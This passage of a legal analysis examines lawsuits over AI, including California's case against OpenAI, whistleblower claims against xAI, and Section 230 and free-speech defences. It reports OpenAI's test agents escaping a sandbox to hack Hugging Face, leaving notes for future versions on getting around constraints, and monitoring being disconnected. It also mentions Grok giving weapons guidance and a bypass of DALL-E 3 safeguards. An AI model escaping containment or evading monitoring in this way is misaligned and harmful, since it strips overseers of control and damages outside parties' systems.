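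The pause in training that OpenAI announced in September ended on October 1, according to Bonta's lawyers, so it gives the company little argument against an injunction.

Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and his lawyers say OpenAI replied with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. Withholding documents doesn't make the earlier assurances false, but it explains why the state is suing before it knows how many incidents there were, since discovery in a lawsuit is harder to refuse.

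### OpenAI's answer

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also complained that California has singled out OpenAI over a problem common to every major lab, and there is some truth in this. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during similar tests.

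The argument could backfire as a legal defence. If every lab knows that agents escape, an escape is foreseeable, and foreseeability is central to Bonta's case. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the risk of models exploiting the infrastructure around them came up in that job. Bonta rejects any defence that blames the agents, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

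California gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December 2026.

### Public nuisance against tobacco, guns and opioids

Public nuisance law was first used against blocked highways and foul-smelling workshops. It doesn't require a sale, a false statement or an intent to cause harm. A public official can sue without showing special injury, a requirement that may defeat the nonprofits' claim. But the state, like the nonprofits, must show that the defendant created or helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference.

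Since the 1990s, governments have tried to use nuisance law against whole industries, and have often done better in negotiations than in court. States suing cigarette makers pleaded nuisance alongside fraud and other claims. A federal judge threw out Texas's nuisance claim in 1997, but the companies still settled with Texas, and in 1998 they agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years. Few judges ruled on whether selling cigarettes was a nuisance.

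Cities that sued gun makers mostly lost. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claim, largely because the makers sold guns lawfully and didn't control the criminals who did the shooting. Congress barred most such suits in 2005, with an exception for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. New York passed a gun nuisance statute in 2021 to use that exception, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2025.

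The opioid cases produced settlements totaling more than $50 billion and contradictory rulings. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed him two years later. It held that nuisance law doesn't cover the making and selling of lawful products, and noted that the company had no control over its pills after selling them. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for filling suspicious prescriptions, and Walgreens later settled for $230 million. In 2024 Ohio's supreme court held that the state's product liability act ruled out nuisance claims of this kind.

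The recurring objection in the gun and opioid cases is that the company sold a lawful product and somebody else caused the harm. OpenAI can't make that objection about the July attack, because it hadn't sold the agents to anybody, it set them their task, and it could have shut the test down. The attack therefore looks more like a traditional nuisance, such as a factory tank leaking into a river, than like the sale of a gun. The Florida Attorney General's nuisance claim against OpenAI is harder to make because it concerns ChatGPT, a product the public uses, so the Illinois and Oklahoma rulings weigh directly against it.

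Bonta's main difficulty is showing that the injury is public, because an intrusion into one company's servers is normally a private one. His lawyers answer that any product or service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. That danger would affect nearly everyone, and the fear of it has a better basis than the fear of power lines that the California Supreme Court rejected, because OpenAI has already lost control of its agents dozens of times. The state's case would be strongest if it relied on incidents in which many Californians lost the use of a service, rather than on a break-in at a foreign health database.

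### The 15-state letter and Alabama's subpoena

Fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman on August 3. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relies on press reports and on statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The attorneys general say OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes", but they name no specific statute. The privacy theory depends on whether the agents took anybody's personal data, which was still unclear when KQED reported the attack. Data breach laws also mostly impose duties on whoever holds the data, which here would be Hugging Face, the victim.

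The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI:

- preserve 11 categories of documents, including any notes in which agents told future versions of themselves how to get around OpenAI's constraints
- protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct from retaliation
- stop all internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking, until it shows that it can run them responsibly

Only a court can order a developer to stop testing its models' hacking ability, and such an order would do harm. Developers learn from these tests that a model is dangerous, so a lab that stopped testing but kept training would know less about what it was building. An order to improve containment and monitoring would address the same concern with less harm.

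The letter may prove most useful as a record of warning signs that, if accurately reported, gave OpenAI reason to expect trouble. The attorneys general cite reports that agents had left such notes before July, that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that employees struggled to keep up with the data from several fast-running evaluations.

On August 24, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who had signed the letter, issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents. His office says it is investigating whether OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. The act bans specific sales practices, along with unconscionable, false, misleading or deceptive conduct in trade generally. Marshall called the incident an "AI lab leak", but a lab that leaks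 a virus has been careless, which isn't the same as deceiving a customer. Alabama will need either to show that OpenAI broke a promise or to persuade a judge that running a test badly was unconscionable.

### Whose intent, and whose access?

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation. The act would probably apply if a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out.

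Access is the easier element to attribute to OpenAI. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke both the CFAA and California law when its software kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. OpenAI's agents were also its software, so a court could find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers. However, the people at Power Ventures chose to send their program to Facebook, whereas OpenAI's staff intended the hacking to stay inside the sandbox.

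California's Penal Code section 502 is slightly broader, because it also covers someone who "causes to be accessed" a computer. OpenAI plainly caused the access in the ordinary sense, but the section still requires the defendant to act knowingly and without permission. In civil suits, it also makes a parent with custody responsible for a child's hacking. The legislature therefore knew how to make one person liable for another's hacking, but it wrote no such rule for the owner of a program.

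Bonta's complaint says the signs of an escape were "ignored or missed," and liability therefore depends largely on which of the two happened. If employees missed the signs, they were at worst careless, and neither statute covers carelessness. If someone saw that agents were using outsiders' computers and let the test continue, a prosecutor could argue that later intrusions were knowing.

Hugging Face could bring its own civil claim under the CFAA if it lost at least $5,000, but it would have to prove the same intent. The act also doesn't allow claims under it for negligent software design, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to sue OpenAI just for building a bad sandbox. A negligence claim under common law is more promising. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil suits to rest on negligence, and note that each new incident makes it easier to argue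 that the next one was foreseeable.

### Employees, dogs and worms

If 700 OpenAI employees, rather than agents, had broken into Hugging Face to do well in a company test, OpenAI would probably have to pay for the damage, even if it had forbidden them to leave the test network. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. But that rule requires a wrong committed by another person with their own intent, and an AI agent is not legally a person, so it can't commit one. A court would have to extend the rule to cover agents, and it might hesitate to do so in a criminal case.

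An animal's owner can be liable for the harm it does, whatever the animal intended. Under California's Civil Code, a dog's owner is liable for its bites even if it had never bitten anyone before. For other harm, an owner who knew or had reason to know of an animal's dangerous habits is generally liable without further proof of carelessness. Bonta's allegations would fit that second rule well, since he says OpenAI was well aware that its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive or deceptive actions. However, no court appears to have applied that rule to software, and it leads to compensation, not a hacking conviction.

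The nearest criminal precedent involves a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one in November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that he only had to intend the unauthorised access. He didn't choose each computer, so the lack of a human decision at the moment of entry is no defence in itself. But he had designed the worm to enter other people's machines, and a prosecutor can't say that of OpenAI's test on the current evidence.

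### What would survive without the safety promises

If OpenAI had never publicly described its testing, California would lose its claim that the company misled customers about monitoring and sandboxes, along with any penalties counted per misleading statement. Alabama's investigation would also be much weaker, because OpenAI's silence about a test is harder to call deceptive than a false description of one.

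The nuisance claim would survive, since it rests on what OpenAI did and the danger it created. The argument that the testing was an unfair business practice would also survive, though a judge who requires harm to consumers might reject it. A single document showing that OpenAI knew its sandbox leaked would help prove both that its assurances were false and that its tests were unreasonable.

Using deception law to regulate tests also has the awkward effect of bearing hardest on companies that publish detailed safety policies and then fall short of them. If a lab had published nothing and its agents attacked a stranger's servers, a prosecutor would have no statement to contradict, and California would have to win on nuisance or unfairness alone.

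## Which laws can a whistleblower rely on?

An employee who warns that an AI model is dangerous usually has legal protection in the United States only if the warning also reports lawbreaking. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular fields, such as nuclear power, aviation and securities, but not for AI, so Devin Kim's suit over his dismissal from xAI cites a federal ban on weapons instruction and a California consumer statute. He can win without proving that xAI broke either law if he had good reason to believe it did, told someone with authority, and lost his job partly because he told them.

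### What section 1102.5 protects

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee can tell a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the section doesn't list journalists or outside researchers. It protects employees even if reporting problems is part of their job, which matters for safety staff. It doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets.

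Section 1102.5 protects an engineer who tells her manager that the company advertises its chatbot as tested by doctors when no doctor has seen it. She is reporting a likely breach of consumer law, so he can't fire her for it. If she instead tells him that the chatbot flatters lonely people and that she finds this immoral, the section doesn't protect her unless she can connect the flattery to a law, even though the flattery may well be more harmful than the false advertising.

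A whistleblower can also be protected when she is wrong about the law. Manuel Contreras accused his employer, Green Thumb Produce, of breaking California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The act covers only pay gaps based on sex, race or ethnicity, as Ettinger (2025) explains in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, and his was based on none of these. A jury awarded him more than $182,000, according to the National Law Review, but the judge threw out the whistleblower verdict because Contreras had misunderstood the act. An appeals court restored it in December 2025. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* quotes the court as saying that nothing requires an employee to "prove an actual violation".

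However, the court said an employee can't rely on a law that doesn't exist. The employee's belief must also be objectively reasonable, and some employees lose on this point. In *Veto v. the Boeing Company*, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling made against a Boeing employee without a trial.

### Who has to prove what

Wallen Lawson stocked a paint company's products in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and the company wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. He had also been missing his sales targets, and some months later the company fired him. A federal judge ruled against him because he couldn't show that the company had used his poor performance as a pretext.

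In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the judge had used the wrong test. The employee must first show that whistleblowing was, more likely than not, a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee whose work was poor can therefore win unless the employer proves that it would have fired them for that alone. The employee must still prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

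Section 98.6 of the Labor Code also helps employees who are dismissed soon after a protected report. Since 2024, it has presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report, though the employer can try to rebut the presumption.

### What Kim says he reported

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. In December the company promoted him to lead research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. The complaint that his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in June 2026 describes these warnings:

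| Date | Warning | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after the release of Grok's image generator | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on bombs and biological weapons | Hendrycks, and Ba at an unstated date |
| From June 2025 | Grok is biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | The weapons risk again, with proposals for stronger biological tests and for training Grok to refuse | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
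| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination in the model | The legal department, Ba and others |
| September 12, 2025 | Progress of the project on Grok's bias | Elon Musk |

Section 1102.5 protects a report only if it reaches the right kind of person. The August report to the legal department clearly qualifies. The weapons warnings are less certain to qualify, because Hendrycks was an adviser and Paster led research, and both may have lacked the authority to correct anything. Kim's weapons claim may therefore depend on his conversations with Ba, his supervisor. Kim says that he once raised the possibility of Grok helping someone develop anthrax, and that Ba indicated this wasn't a concern. He also says that Ba called AI safety "useless" and remarked that "AI will kill us all anyway".

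xAI could answer that everyone in the industry already knew about these risks, so Kim disclosed nothing. That argument is weak. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the employer already has the information.

### Testing the laws he cites

The weapons statute fits worst. Kim's lawyers cite only the knowledge branch of section 842(p), and his own wording, "knew or had reason to know", is looser than that branch's standard. The lawyers identify no user whom xAI knew to be planning violence, and they quote no answer in which Grok explained a weapon to anyone.

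Kim was also describing what Grok could do, while section 1102.5 protects information that discloses "a violation". xAI can argue that Kim was predicting a crime, not reporting one.

Kim's mistake about the required mental state is probably forgivable, since a jury could find Contreras's belief reasonable even though he overlooked the central element of the Equal Pay Act. Kim only confused two neighbouring standards in a statute that does cover instructions for biological weapons. But according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, an ambiguous official document and remarks by a deputy labor commissioner had encouraged Contreras's mistake. Kim points to no official source for his. Contreras also had a tenth-grade education, and jurors may expect more of Kim, an engineer who could ask the company's lawyers.

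xAI will probably say as well that Kim talked about danger, and that his lawyers found the statutes afterwards. His account leaves room for this, because it doesn't say that he mentioned any law when he warned about bombs and anthrax. He may not have needed to. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), an appeals court let a prosecutor's claim go ahead although he had urged his office to drop a murder case without expressly saying that it was breaking the law.

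The consumer statutes suit Kim better, because neither requires xAI to have known anything about a user. Section 1770(a)(5) of the Consumers Legal Remedies Act would cover false assurances to consumers that Grok was safe, unbiased and accurate, which Kim believed xAI was giving. His study contradicts such assurances, since it concluded that Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. But a report that a model is biased reveals a false claim only if the company has claimed otherwise, and his lawyers quote no advertisement. The closest statement they quote is xAI's description of its model as "truth-seeking". If they can produce specific assurances to customers, the consumer statutes become his strongest ground.

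Kim also cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which adds little here beyond the laws it borrows.

Section 11549.63 of the Government Code looks the most relevant but may be the least useful. It declares that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, and it names bioterrorism among the risks that call for guardrails. But in the text in AGORA's *California SB 896 Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), these are things the legislature "finds and declares", and a company can hardly violate a finding. The rest of the act concerns state government. It requires two state bodies to update reports on AI, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024). The Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by California businesses, does bind companies and would have been a firmer choice, though it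 generally requires proof of intentional discrimination.

Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing required by European Union rules, until Musk intervened. This is one of the complaint's more serious accusations, but it gives Kim no protection because Section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law and he doesn't say that he reported the episode to anyone.

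### The dismissal and the five claims

Kim briefed Musk on Friday, September 12, 2025, and was preparing a demonstration for the following week. On Monday evening, Kim says, Ba took him to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected. Ba had Kim end the call and fired him. Kim told Hendrycks that night that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the decision.

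Kim could win on these facts even though the laws he cites fit imperfectly. He needs only one report protected by one of the four statutes, and he delivered his written report on discrimination only weeks before Ba fired him. Shifting explanations for a firing are classic evidence of a hidden motive. If Kim shows that a protected report contributed to his dismissal, xAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, but Kim describes a promotion and no complaints about his work.

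xAI has an alternative explanation available in Kim's own account. At the Friday meeting, Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models, and that Ba could not. A jury might conclude that Ba got rid of a subordinate who was making him look bad, which is petty but not necessarily retaliation for reporting lawbreaking. The contributing-factor test lets both motives exist together, so Kim would still win if his reports played a real part.

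Kim's best witness, Hendrycks, also has a connection to him that xAI's lawyers will raise. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Kim makes five claims:

- retaliation under section 1102.5(b)
- retaliation under section 98.6, where the 90-day presumption should cover his reports of July, August and September
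- wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a judge-made claim
- unfair competition under the UCL
- breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract

*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) supports the public policy claim. The California Supreme Court sided with an inspector who said he had lost his job for objecting to the shipment of defective aircraft parts, and it found the policy in federal safety regulations. The Government Code section might also count as a policy, even if no company can violate it, but a court would have to accept a legislative finding in place of the binding rules in *Green*.

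The UCL claim could bring Kim little. The UCL doesn't provide the punitive damages he asks for, and it can't compensate him for lost future earnings.

In the last claim, Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. California courts are reluctant to use the duty of good faith to protect at-will employees unless the dismissal cheats them of something they have already earned. Unvested shares may not qualify, but they could still matter a great deal as lost compensation under the retaliation claims. When Kim sued, SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, was about to make the largest stock market debut in history.

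No answer from xAI or SpaceX and no ruling has become public since Kim sued. The case may never produce a ruling on the laws Kim cites, because the parties could settle or xAI could ask for private arbitration if his contract provides for it.

### Earlier complaints to federal agencies

Shane Jones took his concerns outside Microsoft while he was still an engineer there. In December 2023 he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. After reporting his concerns internally for months, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024. He said the tool produced sexualised images of women in response to harmless prompts, such as one for a car accident, and that it drew teenagers with assault rifles.

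Jones's complaint was close to an ordinary deception case. Microsoft marketed the product to everyone, and its Android app was rated suitable for all ages, although Jones had told the company that the product produced violent and sexual images. He asked for clearer disclosures and an adult rating, or for Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and within days it blocked some of the prompts he had mentioned. The FTC confirmed it had received the letter, but no enforcement case appears to have followed. The FTC has no programme that protects or pays whistleblowers.

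Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for departure agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's employment and departure agreements. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so.

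This theory is much easier to prove than Kim's because the contract itself is the violation, so nobody has to show what a chatbot told a user or what a manager was thinking. It would also have achieved much less. The SEC could have struck out the clauses and fined OpenAI, but staff would have gained only the freedom to report securities violations, which a dangerous model usually doesn't involve. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the agreements.

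### What SB 53 adds

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gave some AI employees a right to report danger itself. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, two weeks after Kim's dismissal, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Metaverse Law, a law firm, describes it as protecting internal whistleblowers who report risks posed by frontier models, but the protection is much narrower than that.

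Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2 prohibit a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports that the developer has broken the act's rules on safety plans and incident reports, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a very high computing threshold. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but the dangerous activities don't have to be illegal.

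A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from one of the listed causes, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Providing information that people can easily get elsewhere doesn't count. Kim's warning about anthrax might qualify, but his warning about racial bias would not. Neither would a warning that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, because each death would be a separate incident.

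The act also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports, which addresses much of what OpenAI's whistleblowers complained about. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors and officers at least quarterly. The burden of proof is the same as in *Lawson*.

The act does not cover most of a company's workforce. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors, outside testers and employees with other jobs. Kim moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025, so he would probably have qualified from then on if the act had been in force. He might not have qualified in January 2025, when he first warned about biological weapons, because he was running research tools.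 An employee outside the safety team can still use section 1102.5, but must again point to a law that was broken.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, and companies could not use employment contracts or arbitration clauses to take away these protections. A dismissed worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department didn't decide in time.

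Under this bill, Kim could have argued about how dangerous Grok was instead of whether xAI knew its users' plans. He would still have had to show that the danger was specific, which is harder for a model that might help someone cause harm than for one that has already given out a working recipe. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

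## Do Section 230, free speech or federal preemption block these claims?

Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that protects online services from liability for other people's content, probably does not protect a company whose own model wrote the content. Free speech is a better defence, particularly when a plaintiff blames a chatbot for its ideas or for accurate information, but it doesn't cover false advertising or knowingly helping with a crime. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has helped AI companies little so far because Congress hasn't passed the bills that would put it into effect.

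### Hosting content and creating it

In 1995 a New York judge held the online service Prodigy responsible for an anonymous user's accusations against a brokerage firm, partly because Prodigy screened what its users posted. Congress responded with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a diner posts a lie about a restaurant on a review site, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the site.

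An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, and Section 230 does not protect a service for text it helped create.

The leading case on when a service helps to develop unlawful content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it matched them by their answers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the company for questions it wrote or answers it required, but did protect it for a blank box in which users could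 write whatever they liked. Roommates.com won the case in 2012, when the court decided that housing law doesn't regulate the choice of a flatmate.

Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so AI companies can't use it as a defense to charges under section 842(p), the ban on weapons instruction, or the federal hacking statute. The exception doesn't cover state crimes or, as most courts read it, civil suits that rely on a federal crime. So OpenAI could raise Section 230 against Florida's prosecutors, and a chatbot maker could raise it against a plaintiff who sues under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) over a violation of section 842(p).

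### Does the company provide the chatbot's answers?

If a user asks whether a local dentist has ever lost his licence and the chatbot invents a suspension, the company can't attribute the accusation to another content provider, because the user only asked a question and no one else supplied the answer. This is the main reason most scholars doubt that Section 230 covers generated text. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision as a congressman, takes the same view, according to the magazine Reason. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023.

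Jess Miers argued the opposite in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT and Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She reasoned that a chatbot produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and that it draws on text other people wrote, much as a search engine composes snippets from web pages. Companies could add that a model only "remixes" its training data. A commentary in the Daily Journal replies that this argument fails if the false statement did not exist before the chatbot made it, and cites Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words and phrases they have already encountered.

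The argument that the information came from prompts or sources is much stronger for some outputs than for others. If a chatbot with a search function quotes a newspaper's false report word for word, the newspaper provided the information. If a user pastes in a libellous letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected, the user provided the libel. The argument is much weaker for the dog shampoo review that Rytr's software wrote, because the user typed four words and the software made up the dog it described.

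It is harder to say whether Section 230 covers Grok's edited photographs, because the user supplied the picture and the instruction to undress the person in it, and Grok made the new image. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thinks the case could show how far Section 230 extends. Under the *Roommates.com* test, xAI seems unlikely to be immune, since Grok added the part that makes such an image unlawful.

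### Two rulings about scam advertisements

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over the Facebook and Instagram ads that had drawn them in. They alleged that the scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates more text and images to promote an advertiser's message. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Seeborg as accepting that the scammers had inspired the language but calling it "still the creation of Meta". Goldman reads the decision as leaving Section 230 little role whenever a model produces something new.

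On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's software had spread the fraudulent ads to more people, not that it had written them, and he held that Section 230 protects spreading users' content.

Some lawyers think the judge went further than necessary in *Bouck*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call his finding that the ads could be Meta's own creation unprecedented, and say he could have relied on Meta's material contribution to them instead. The difference matters to a chatbot maker because helping with someone else's fraud usually raises the question of what the company knew, while a company that creates the false statement may be liable as the speaker.

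*Bouck* also bears on whether a company knows what only its software has seen. Meta said that no person had looked at the ads, because it had automated the review. Seeborg called this "confounding" and said that giving the job to a program did not let Meta plead ignorance. Goldman, on his blog, considers this treatment superficial, and the ruling came early in a civil fraud case. But it is a rare instance of an American judge refusing to accept automation as an excuse for not knowing.

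Companies that use AI to remove or rank users' posts have a stronger Section 230 defense than companies that use it to write. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a court in the same federal district held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website doesn't lose its Section 230 protection by moderating with generative AI.

### Why AI companies rarely rely on Section 230

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, partly because companies have not asked courts to. Character.AI did not raise the defence against the mother of the 14-year-old who killed himself, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took that as a sign that companies doubt it would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains the choice as tactical, since a company that can win on ordinary grounds has no need to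 risk a ruling that would strip the whole industry of the defence. Plaintiffs still expect companies to raise it, and Vandana Joshi tries to refute it in advance in her complaint over the Florida State University shooting (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

Claims about a company's own promises also usually avoid Section 230. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), a teenager had killed himself after anonymous users harassed him through an app whose maker had promised to unmask and ban bullies. The Ninth Circuit let his family sue over the broken promise but barred their claims that anonymous messaging was a dangerous product. California's complaint about OpenAI's testing assurances is also about a company's own promises.

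The other kind of claim is about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, and the Ninth Circuit allowed their suit because Snap had made the filter itself. On April 10, 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general proceed with a suit over Instagram features that allegedly addict children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The states suing OpenAI can cite that ruling, and they have an easier argument than Massachusetts had, because Instagram shows users posts that other people wrote, while OpenAI's models generate their own output.

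Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. An AI company that raises the defence in the western states may now have to go through discovery before an appeals court considers it. Techdirt, a technology blog, objects that the provision's real value was getting weak cases thrown out before they became expensive. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from the firm that defended Character.AI, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of a case.

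In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. Congress has not passed it, and under current rulings plaintiffs have not needed it.

### Is a chatbot's output speech, and whose?

The First Amendment restrains the government, and courts treat an award of damages under state law as government action. A company can therefore raise a First Amendment defense against a private plaintiff as well as an attorney general. Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output depends on who, if anyone, is speaking.

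The chatbot has no rights of its own, because it is not a person. The company might be the speaker, since it chooses the training data and writes the standing instructions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this is still true when the platform's owners leave the choice to an AI and no person has chosen a message.

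Users have the strongest free speech claim. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, which readers have regardless of who or what wrote the text. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely heavily on this right in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). Peter Salib responds in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that model outputs should not get the protection that people's statements get, because nobody intends to communicate the particular sentences a model produces.

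A company that pleads both Section 230 and the First Amendment risks contradicting itself, because it has to argue that the text came from somebody else while also claiming it as its own speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that generated content could lose both protections. The firm draws on an August 2026 ruling by Judge Edward Davila, who held that social media feeds reflect users' preferences and are not the platforms' expression. An AI company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' First Amendment right to read the output, which doesn't depend on who wrote it.

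### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando issued in May 2025. At that stage she had to accept as true the account given by Sewell Setzer III's mother. Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, some of whom professed love for him or engaged in sexual role play. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, gave up basketball and withdrew from his family. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a character that he could come home to her right then. The character urged him to, and moments later he killed himself.

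His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the suit sought to restrict speech that its users had a right to receive. In its motion, quoted by AEI, the company pointed out that courts had repeatedly dismissed suits by families who blamed songs, films or video games for a suicide or a killing.

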